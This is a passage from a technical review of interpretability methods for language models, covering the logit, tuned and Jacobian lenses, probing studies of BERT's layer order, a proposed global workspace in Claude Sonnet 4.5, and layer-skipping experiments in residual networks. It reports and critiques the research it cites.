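Belrose and colleagues blamed two things. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so leaving them out produces a vector unlike anything the unembedding normally receives. Representations also drift, so that a direction may mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 30. Their tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which is a matrix followed by a constant shift:

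TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l can undo a rotation like the one in the tea-and-coffee example, and the vector b_l stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers. Each layer has its own A_l and b_l. Researchers train them on ordinary text, without changing the model, to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's reading.

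With this correction, the readings came much closer to the final prediction in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested, and they improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The researchers took this as support for iterative inference, the view that successive layers each slightly improve a single prediction.

They also checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's reading, then for the next most important direction at a right angle to it, and so on. Then they removed the same directions from the model itself. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. In another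 test, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from a different text, and compared the changes in the lens's reading and the model's output. These changes were more alike in later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These checks don't answer the main objection to the tuned lens, which is that its training can teach it to produce an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose the model has to name the capital of France. By layer 10, the vector contains a "France" direction and a "capital wanted" direction, but the model doesn't look up the answer until layer 20. The lens for layer 10 can learn from thousands of texts that both directions often come before "Paris". It might add one point to "Paris" and "French" whenever it detects the "France" direction, and one point to "Paris" and "London" whenever it detects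 the "capital wanted" direction. "Paris" then gets two points and becomes the lens's top prediction at layer 10.

The causal checks would still succeed here, because the model does need the directions for "France" and "capital wanted". Belrose and colleagues point out that their training objective does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. But this compares the lens with the whole model, and a claim about where something happens requires comparing the lens with only the layers up to that point.

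For some purposes, the choice between these lenses hardly matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies when a model settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. After each written step, the researchers used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. The tuned lens gave the same result at least 99.2% of the time, but this only weakly confirms the logit lens results because the tuned lens is a modified logit lens. Patchscopes, a less closely related method in which the model itself puts an activation into words, agreed on about 75% of steps.

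### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the trained map with a measured one. They asked how the final vectors would change if one slightly changed a vector in layer l. The answer is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each of its entries is the rate at which one number in a final vector changes as one number in the layer-l vector changes. They averaged these matrices over 1,000 passages of text:

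J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_l(t), over passages, positions t and positions t′ at or after t

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_l leaves every vector unchanged, the method is the same as the logit lens. In the tea-and-coffee example, where a later layer turns the vector back, J_l would apply that same turn, and the method would correctly give "tea". Because the average includes later positions, the method also detects words that the model may output several tokens later.

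A tuned lens is a kind of regression, so it measures what usually occurs together, while a Jacobian measures the effect of a small change. Suppose a later layer adds one point to "Paris" if the France signal is above 0.5, and the signal is always either 0 or 1. Across many texts, a signal of 1 goes with an extra point for "Paris", so a regression attributes the whole point to the signal. But raising the signal from 1 to 1.01 changes nothing, so the Jacobian attributes none of the point to it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives a similar explanation of the Jacobian's advantage, which is that the change is too small to trigger the further processing that would normally follow. Real layers rarely switch this sharply, however. Where they respond smoothly, the Jacobian includes their average effect too, so a Jacobian lens can also attribute some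 of the later layers' work to an earlier one.

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts where the model needs a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, which is the failure we would expect if the objection is right. Overall, the tuned lens recovered the fewest hidden concepts. The Jacobian lens recovered the most on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them.

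They also changed vectors along the directions that the lens picks out. The model normally answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, it answered "6". On questions that needed an intermediate step, removing directions found by the Jacobian lens changed the output about twice as much as removing those found by the other lenses. This is partly because the Jacobian lens's directions are defined by their effect on the output, so the recovery of hidden concepts is better evidence.

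When Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. They consider the Jacobian lens's weaker predictions an advantage, because a lens that predicts the answer well can hide the steps that lead to it. The results also mean that a smooth approach to the final answer, which had seemed to show how the model works, depends partly on the choice of lens.

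### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5. This could be because early layers do low-level parsing and don't yet represent concepts, though Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. The early layers may also contain words in a form that the lens can't read, because a single average matrix is a poor summary of what the remaining two-thirds of a large model does.

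One of their experiments bears on this without using the lens. They replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the resulting vector shifted gradually from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the model, where the lens starts to give sensible readings, it switched sharply between the two. So something in the model changes at around that depth. But a vector that blends two countries still contains information, so the experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers have nothing to read.

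Even in the middle layers, the lens covers only part of what the model represents. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, but none for a name made of several tokens, such as Wolverhampton. When a model reads about blackmail, the lens can show only the fragment "black". The few dozen lens directions active at once account for at most 10% of the variation in the vectors.

Averaging also biases the lens. It will miss a direction that raises a word's score in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half, because the average effect is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the lens favours "coherent features", which behave like directions in which small disturbances grow most, and do so consistently, as they pass through a system. The lens found such features in open models better than standard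 alternatives did. In a controlled task, making a feature more or less coherent changed the lens's response as the theory predicted. Whether a concept shows up in the lens therefore depends on both whether and how the model represents it.

Attempts to repeat the results on other models have had mixed success. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using a lens based on only 25 passages. The tests on translation and typing errors worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or a weaker model. In questions with an intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself worked better throughout. The reviewer suspected that the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which are already closely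 related in the model.

An attempt to use the Jacobian lens on the small and medium versions of GPT-2 failed. It predicted the next token worse than the logit lens at 33 of the 34 layers tested. The Jacobian lens also predicts the next token badly in Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so this result alone may not be surprising. But the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which it should be good at. Neither measure tests whether the lens finds hidden intermediate concepts, so it might still find some in GPT-2, if such small models have them. More tests should follow, because Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models, now offers ready-made lenses for ten more open models from four families on its *jacobian lens* page.

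### Do early layers guess common words?

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to argue that models "guess, then refine". They gave four open models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, this was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's final predictions. About 80% of the early guesses of these common tokens had changed by the final layer, as had almost all early guesses of rarer tokens.

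They explain this with an argument from good design. An early layer has processed little of the context, so its best strategy is to predict words that are common everywhere. They add that training naturally produces this strategy. But training rewards a language model only for the last layer's prediction, so a good guess after layer 1 isn't rewarded unless it helps the later layers. The tuned lens, however, is trained at every layer to match the final prediction as closely as possible.

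We can work out what a tuned lens would do with a vector that contained no information about the text. It would have to give the same probabilities q every time, and the q with the smallest average KL divergence from the model's final predictions is simply their average:

q(v) = average of p(v) over all texts.

The top token under q is always the same very common one, so a lens that had learned nothing would make the model appear to always start by guessing a common word. Gurnee and colleagues found something close to this in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing there, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the shift b_l, which is the same for every text.

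Gupta and colleagues found the opposite with the logit lens, whose early-layer predictions are mostly tokens outside the thousand most common. They reasonably dismiss this as a failure to decode the early layers, since nearly the whole vocabulary is outside the top thousand and random noise would usually produce such tokens. Still, one lens shows rare words and the other shows common ones when applied to the same vectors, and it isn't clear that either result comes from the model.

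They tried to rule out the lens as the source in several ways. They compared the average probability that the tuned lens gave each token with the token's average probability at the final layer, and the two matched. But q would match perfectly, so this doesn't distinguish a model that guesses from a lens that has learned nothing. They also argued that a bias in the lens would affect all layers, since they trained every layer's lens in the same way. But a lens will fall back on common words only where it can't extract a better prediction, which is most likely in the early layers.

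In their best test, they retrained the lens while cutting the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000. In early layers, "the" was still the second most common top reading. This is evidence that the vectors themselves favour common words, but it would be stronger if they had cut the influence of all the common tokens at once. If common words share a direction in the unembedding, a lens that learns to favour "of" and "and" will also favour "the".

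The readings can't come entirely from a constant, because then the top token would always be the same. It is still unclear how much the early vectors contribute. One could test this by running the lens on vectors from the wrong texts. If its early predictions matched the model's final predictions for the original texts just as well as before, they would be coming from the lens rather than the vectors.

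Some of their other results depend on the answer. They report that words such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives take until about layer 20. But a lens that always ranks "the" first would appear to find the answer at the first layer whenever the answer is "the". The finding about answers with several tokens is harder to explain this way. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. It makes sense that predicting "City" takes less computation once "New York" is already in the text.

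An experiment that doesn't use a lens also supports the "refine" half of the claim. Gupta and colleagues took a vector from a run in which the model had to label a sentence "positive" or "negative", and inserted it into a run on a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a later one. This suggests that the vector begins to determine which kind of answer the model gives partway through the layers. The tuned lens had indicated roughly the right layer for this change in three of the four models.

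### Whether the model uses what a lens shows

If a lens correctly shows that a vector contains the word "Spanish", it would be natural to assume that the model uses this wherever the language matters. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a reason from good design to expect this: many parts of a model need the same concepts, so each concept should have one consistent direction that they all share, much as good code has clear interfaces.

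Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the direction for France with the one for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. Each time, the model gave the correct answer for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the answer for the swapped-in item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. These results show that the model uses shared directions to answer different questions, but that those directions don't contain all the information it uses.

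To find out when the model relies on them, Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and set four kinds of task:

- name the language
- answer a question that depends on it, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it
- continue the passage
- say whether the passage switches to another language partway through

The name of the language was about equally readable in all four. The researchers then replaced it with the name of another language, for example Spanish with French, at the tokens of the question. The model then named the language as "French", gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text.

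The model must have had another source of information about the language for the last two tasks. It may have used the passage itself, since the exchange affected only the question. But the passage was just as available when the model had to name the language, and there the exchange changed its answer. So the same readable word determined the result in two tasks and had almost no influence in the other two. A researcher with only the lens readings could not have told which tasks depended on the word.

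Conversely, the lens can fail to show something the model computes. Some texts have lines of roughly equal length, and a model that continues one has to know when to start a new line. Sonnet 4.5 does this well, so it must keep track of how many characters each line contains. Yet when it was simply continuing such a text, the lens showed almost no numbers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties, and the line breaks did not move.

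When they instead asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions in one passage, and the model answered "46". The same exchange changed its answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, so that the model had to work out the number without saying it, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the exchange changed the answer from "F" to "S". The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

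Sonnet 4.5 seems to keep a character count for line breaks in a form that the lens can't read, and to produce a readable version only when a task requires one. An engineer would probably count the characters once and store the result where both the line-breaking and question-answering routines could read it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models need the readable form for flexible tasks but not for routine ones, though they can't yet predict which kind a new task will be.

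## Looking for processing stages in the expected order

Before neural networks became standard, engineers usually built language software as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the grammar of the sentence, and later ones picked out names, determined who did what to whom, and decided which phrases referred to the same thing. Each program relied on earlier programs' results. If a network has to solve the same problems, it seems reasonable to expect its layers to solve them in the same order.

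### The old pipeline in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for this order in BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. Unlike the models discussed so far, BERT can use later tokens when processing earlier ones.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" trained a small classifier on BERT's vectors for each of eight labelling tasks, without changing BERT. A classifier that had to label "Toronto" as a place or an organisation received only the vectors at that word. Any information it used about the rest of the sentence must therefore have reached those vectors through attention.

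They assigned layers to tasks in two ways. In the first, the classifier received a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers,

h = γ · Σ_l s_l · h_l

where γ is an overall scale and the weights s_l, which add up to 1, come from training the classifier. The average layer under these weights, Σ_l l · s_l, is the task's "centre of gravity". In the second, they trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score:

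Δ_l = score(l) − score(l−1)

expected layer = Σ_l l · Δ_l / Σ_l Δ_l

The sums start at layer 1, so examples that the classifier can label from the embeddings alone don't count.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues place named entities between grammar and semantic roles, but their two measures give different positions for them. Many names could be labelled correctly after layer 1, which gives a low expected layer, while the mixing weights were slightly larger overall for high layers. The 12-layer version had much the same order, with each task at roughly the same fraction of the network's depth.

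The order was in textbooks long before anyone measured it, which gives the design-rationale argument some support. But neither the argument nor the measurements establish which layers to expect. The largest improvements in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that simple cues are enough for many examples, so a few early layers bring most of the improvement even if the fullest information comes later.

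An average can also fall on a layer where nothing special happens. For some tasks about meaning, the mixing weights were close to uniform. Perfectly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 would put the centre of gravity at layer 12, even though that layer mattered no more than any other.

### Why single sentences can break the order

Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the 12-layer model. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers for the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic-role classifier had identified Toronto as the thing that someone "smoked", or beat. In another sentence, the classifiers first labelled "today" as a date and only later labelled "china today" as the name of a television network. The semantic role changed after that, which is the reverse of the order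 for Toronto.

The average order can still be correct. Suppose that three-quarters of names are readable from layer 1 and the rest, like Toronto, only from layer 9. The expected layer for names is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.

If all semantic roles become readable at layer 4, names become readable earlier on average. But in a quarter of cases the name becomes readable five layers after the role, and no name becomes readable at layer 3.

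Averages can even reverse an order that holds for every kind of example. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, sorted examples by the distance between the first and last words that a label involves. For several tasks, greater distances went with higher expected layers. Test sets for different tasks contain different mixtures of distances, which can produce a misleading comparison, as these made-up figures show:

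| Task | Expected layer, short distance | Expected layer, long distance | Test set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 3 | 7 | 25% short, 75% long | 6 |
| Named entities | 4 | 8 | 75% short, 25% long | 5 |

Grammatical links come earlier than names at each distance but later on average, which is a case of Simpson's paradox. In BERT, Slobodkin and colleagues found that links had a lower expected layer than names in every range of distances, but the order reversed when they compared links of nine tokens or more with names of three to five tokens.

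Choosing the mixture of distances separately for each of seven tasks could produce 196 different orders. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so the measurements still rule out most of them, and some of the mixtures would be unusual in real text. But the choice of examples also mattered in less extreme comparisons. Giving two tasks the same mixture made the gap between their expected layers more than 50 times larger for one pair and 86% smaller for another.

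Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original measurements and disputed only their interpretation. Perhaps labels that depend on distant words take more layers, whether they concern grammar or meaning. An engineer could justify that design too, since it makes sense to deal with nearby words first. Coreference often connects distant words, while a part of speech belongs to a single word, so both explanations predict that coreference comes later.

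### Less tidy within each task

The pipeline argument treats part-of-speech tagging as one task. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) examined a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages. Both roughly followed the expected order of tasks. But classifiers at every layer of both models, and even those that used only the embeddings, correctly labeled the same 85% of the words in the part-of-speech test. Any differences in accuracy between layers came from the remaining 1,720 words.

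No single layer was best for all of those words. Accuracy on small, fixed classes of words such as pronouns stopped improving around layer 6. Accuracy on verbs kept improving into later layers than accuracy on nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. De Vries and colleagues concluded that combining several layers might be more useful than choosing the best one.

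The multilingual model's mixing weights also peaked in earlier layers than the Dutch model's for every task, although both models have 12 layers. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a model with many languages and a large vocabulary has to start converting its representations back into specific word pieces sooner. This is plausible, but the explanation came after the measurement. If the multilingual model had peaked later, one could have said that it needed more layers to identify the input language.

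In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the pipeline claim and found no conclusive evidence for a separation by layer. They found stronger patterns when they also considered token positions, training rounds and random seeds, which suggests that depth alone poorly describes how BERT organises linguistic information.

All these experiments measure what a classifier can read from BERT, which, for grammar in particular, is weak evidence of what a model can do. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared how accurately a probe could recover a sentence's grammatical links with whether the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant. For most models, in more than 85% of the types of grammatical contrast tested, the probe's accuracy had largely the same distribution when the model succeeded as when it failed.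 A layer where grammar is easy to read therefore need not be where the model processes the grammar its predictions rely on.

### Grammar and meaning in a larger model

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied the same question in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases, and used both sets of pairs instead of training classifiers.

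Researchers paired sentences with others that had the same grammar or were paraphrases. At each layer, they tested whether sentences that were close together in the model's vector space had partners that were also close together. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if there is no relation. For pairs with the same grammar, it stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the comparison preserved word order. For paraphrases, it was low in early layers and high from the central layers until almost the last one.

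This partly agrees with the pipeline, as Acevedo and colleagues say, because shared meaning becomes detectable later than shared grammar. However, both kinds of information are present together through most of the model's depth. The high early score for grammar also doesn't show that early layers work out the grammar, because the words alone reveal much of it. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech labels in one of their datasets were already correct before BERT's first layer.

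Acevedo and colleagues then removed each kind of information. They averaged the vectors for a sentence's translations into six languages and removed the direction of that average from the sentence's vector. This greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases but hardly affected the grammatical score. Removing the average for sentences with the same grammar did affect the measurements of meaning. We would expect this asymmetry if representations of meaning depend on grammar more than the reverse, but it could also arise if the grammatical average retains traces of meaning. The results were similar in two much smaller models.

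### The argument for a shared workspace

A newer argument from good design is about reasoning. According to global workspace theory, from neuroscience, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that many of them can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes that language models have something with a similar function. One reason to expect this is that a common format lets a model write an intermediate result once and use it in many places. Gurnee and colleagues also give a reason not to expect it, which is that the brain's workspace seems to depend on feedback loops that a transformer lacks.

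A shared format could greatly reduce how much a network has to learn. Suppose 10 parts of a network produce facts about countries and 20 parts use them. If every pair had its own format, the network would have to learn 200 formats. With a shared format, each part only has to learn how to write to it or read from it, which makes 30 things to learn.

Neel Nanda made a more detailed version of the argument in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic published with other invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). In his example, a model reading the name Michael Jordan retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts at the token "Jordan", before the text shows which of them it will need. Nanda expects "basketball" to have a single shared direction, like a clear interface in modular code, because many other names might lead to it and many later circuits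 might use it.

He also suggests how training might produce such an arrangement. Any direction could stand for basketball, as long as the circuits all use the same one. The direction that makes the model output the word "basketball" is a natural candidate, because small adjustments from many different texts could reinforce it, while adjustments towards arbitrary directions cancel out. This is a hypothesis about how training would find the good design, which was simply an assumption in the Wolverhampton argument.

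Nanda says that a model could be organised in other ways. If only one circuit uses another circuit's result, the two may have a private format. That exception is sensible, but it makes the argument harder to refute, because we could explain any missing shared direction by saying that few circuits use the concept. To prevent this, we would have to say in advance which concepts many circuits use.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea of sharing more directly by examining the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the middle of the model, the next layer's MLP amplified the Jacobian lens's directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. They also identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that, by their measure, copied these directions between positions most faithfully. When they planted a concept in the model and asked what it detected, the model named the concept in 54% of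 cases. Removing those heads lowered the rate to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it.

These results support the claim that many parts can read the same directions, but they don't explain why a workspace should be in the middle of the model. If its purpose is to let many layers read a result, the best design would presumably start it as early as possible. A result written at layer 5 of a 50-layer model is available to 45 later layers, and one written at layer 20 to only 30. Other considerations could favour a later start, such as the time needed to work out anything worth sharing, but the argument about reuse gives no way to balance them.

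### Three regions in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5 into three regions, which they call "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". The workspace extends from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. They examined 25 evenly spaced layers, so they could locate each boundary only to within about four percentage points.

Their first evidence comes from comparing lens directions at different layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities. If "spider" is close to "ant" and far from "France" at both layers, the score can be high even if all the directions have rotated. The comparison shows a block of similar layers in the first third, a long middle block and a small one at the end. The first layer can contain little besides the current token and the last has to contain the prediction, so they infer that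 any workspace must be in the middle block. In some models the change is more gradual or the blocks contain smaller ones, and sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper.

Four other statistics change at around the same depths:

| Statistic | First third | Workspace | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | Near zero for most of it | Rises slowly | Jumps |
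| How strongly the lens favours a few words over the rest (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often a top word persists across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| How many dimensions the lens directions span | Few | Most of the residual stream | Rises again slightly |

The five measurements agree, but they aren't independent, because all of them use the lens. If the lens's average matrix for an early layer preserves only a few dimensions of the vectors, as the last row suggests, the scores for all words depend on the same few numbers. The lens would then give poor readings however much information the vectors contained, and this alone would make several of the statistics low.

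Gurnee and colleagues recognised this problem, and their answer to it is the ambiguous-input test, the experiment with blended country names, which doesn't need the lens. They used the mixture

(1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of two countries. They increased α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the resulting vector lay on the line between the vectors for the two unmixed names. From about 38% onwards, the vector's jump from one country to the other stayed about equally sharp, which is some evidence for a real change at that depth, since a process that sharpened the choice a little at every layer would have continued to make it sharper.

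This change may not mark the start of a workspace, because a mechanism that merely corrects unfamiliar inputs to the nearest known country would produce the same switch. In this experiment, even the lens shows that the early region isn't completely empty. It shows the country after only a few layers if the name is unmixed, and by 38% it shows one of the countries even for the most ambiguous mixtures. However, finding a country at the token that names it requires little processing.

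Gurnee and colleagues have doubts about the early boundary too. They say part of the "true workspace" might operate in the first third without appearing in the lens, and they can't tell from the CKA blocks whether it does. They also call their choice of the later boundary somewhat post hoc, because they have no principled definition separating workspace representations from motor ones. Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing but suspects some structural details might not hold in other models. The number of regions also depends on the method. Researchers who delete and swap layers have inferred four stages instead of three.

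### The same function in different places

Models that take images as well as text give a clear example of a function that changes location. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) tested which layers attend to the part of an image that contains the answer to a question, using 100 images with the relevant region marked by boxes. They scored each layer by how reliably its attention gave more weight to pieces of the image inside the box than to those outside, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

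Layers 0 to 5 did this best in two Qwen models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, scoring about 0.75 to 0.77. In GLM-4.6V-Flash, which has 40 layers, layers 15 to 20 did it best. A researcher could easily have concluded from Qwen alone that models look for visual evidence at the start, or from GLM alone that they process the question first.

Raghu and Pandev say that these locations are consistent with where visual information enters each model. The Qwen models receive image features at several layers, while GLM receives them as tokens at the input. But it isn't obvious why this would produce the observed difference, since GLM has all its visual information from the start and yet peaks almost halfway through. It would have been just as reasonable to predict that GLM would peak early because its image features arrive early, and that Qwen would peak later because some of its features arrive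 later. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the entry point. And a model may attend to the right region without using the information there.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, used an intervention instead. At one layer at a time, they replaced the image vectors with those from an image that differed in a single detail, such as a piece of text, and checked whether the answer changed. Simple recognition depended mostly on the first third of the layers. Reading text, counting and locating objects depended on layers from the first third into the middle third. To locate reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model worked on mathematics problems without images. Skipping layers in the last third did the most damage. They treat the division into thirds as approximate.

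Other evidence points to the middle layers. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Qwen3. They recorded the size of each attention head's output while the model solved problems, then looked for pairs of heads whose outputs together carried information that neither carried alone. Such heads were most common in the middle layers. Because the researchers measured the size of the outputs and not their content, the study doesn't show what the heads were combining.

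A second test did concern content. The researchers made sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words, and trained a classifier to recognise patterns from what each layer added to the residual stream. Classifiers trained on one set of words worked best on the other set when they used the middle layers, where the words themselves were also harder to identify. Removing parts of the middle layers disrupted later processing and lowered accuracy more than removing parts of other layers.

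The location still depended on the method. When Zhang and colleagues measured only the MLPs' contributions, the signs of combination grew gradually towards the later middle layers. When they included attention, a more distinct region appeared in the middle. Some of the disagreement with the study that placed reasoning in the last third may come from labels, because one researcher's "late middle" can overlap with another's "late". The models, tasks and measurements also differ, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the models.

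Gurnee's workspace region would be consistent with much of both results, but it covers 54% of the model's depth, so a prediction that reasoning uses some of those layers is hard to get wrong.

### What a design argument can predict

Predictions about the order of stages have held up better than predictions about their locations. Simple recognition comes before counting in the image experiments, and shared grammar is detectable before shared meaning in DeepSeek-V3. But some of this order follows from the architecture, whatever the best design is. A model has to start with its input and end with its prediction, so if its representations change gradually, the middle layers will contain something intermediate. Finding early, middle and late regions is therefore weak support for a claim about good design. Finding that many circuits share directions in the middle region is stronger support, because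 the network could have worked with a separate format for each circuit.

Researchers could still use a general argument from good design to predict a location if they specified what the location depends on. For example, to test whether the place where models find visual evidence depends on where image features enter, they could train otherwise identical models that receive the features at different layers and check whether the peak moves accordingly. If a workspace exists because models need to reuse results, it should start earlier in models whose training gives them more to reuse, unless the results themselves take longer to compute. Researchers could measure this in open models with the ambiguous-input test, without a lens. They would have to predict how far the boundary should move before measuring it, because afterward they could easily find a good reason for it to be at 20% or 60%.

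## Skipping and reordering layers

Researchers can test whether each layer of a network has its own job, like a station on an assembly line, by running a trained model with a layer missing or with its layers in the wrong order. If layers work this way, removing one should ruin the result, just as a car won't drive if it skips the station where workers fit the engine. Swapping two layers should be nearly as bad, because workers can't bolt seats to a floor that isn't there yet. Researchers first tried this with image classifiers and found most layers surprisingly dispensable.

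### Image networks that survive losing a layer

In older image classifiers such as VGG, each layer replaces its input with its output. In residual networks, which appeared in 2015, each block of layers adds its output to a running sum, as the layers of a transformer do. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained both kinds to sort small pictures into ten classes. When they deleted any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, its accuracy fell to chance. When they deleted a single block from a 54-block residual network, accuracy dropped noticeably only if the block was one of the few that reduce the picture's resolution, and even then the drop was modest. With 10 blocks missing, the network still classified about 80% of the pictures correctly. When they shuffled the blocks instead, errors rose smoothly with the amount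 of shuffling.

They explain this by writing out the sum. For two blocks, the result is

h + g_1(h) + g_2(h + g_1(h))

With two blocks, information can pass through both, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. A network with 54 blocks has 2^54 paths, and deleting one block removes only half of them. Veit and colleagues compare the paths to a committee that can lose members and still reach a sensible verdict. They also found that in a 110-layer network, most of the signal that adjusts the network during training travelled along paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

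The committee comparison is loose because the last term in the formula splits into a separate contribution from each path only if g_2 is linear. Otherwise, the second block's contribution depends on the first block's output, and no single path accounts for it.

In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) suggested another explanation, that several successive blocks work on the same description. In their account, the first block gives a rough estimate of each feature and the others refine it, so losing one block only makes the estimate a little worse. Many people had assumed that each layer builds a new, more abstract description from the one below, but then deleting a layer would leave the next one with input it couldn't use.

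If this is right, the early estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low, and they should get closer to the final value from block to block. Greff and colleagues tested this with 5,000 images on a 50-layer network that has four groups of blocks. The average error was close to zero in the first three groups, and the spread of the errors shrank with depth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same pattern would appear if each block merely added a random number with an average of zero and we used the last block's output as the final value. The spread would then shrink because fewer random steps remained.

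### Small steps that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) made the idea more precise in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Their argument concerns the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Let Loss(h) be the loss from turning the vector h directly into a prediction, as the logit lens does.

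After a small step, the value of a function is roughly its old value plus its slope times the step. For a vector, the slope becomes the gradient ∇Loss(h), which lists how fast the loss changes with each number in h. The multiplication becomes a dot product. If the step is what a layer adds, then

Loss(h + g(h)) ≈ Loss(h) + g(h)·∇Loss(h)

The dot product is negative when the layer's addition points at least partly downhill. Applying the same approximation to each layer from l onwards gives

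Loss(h_L) ≈ Loss(h_l) + Σ_j g_j(h_j)·∇Loss(h_j), for j from l to L−1.

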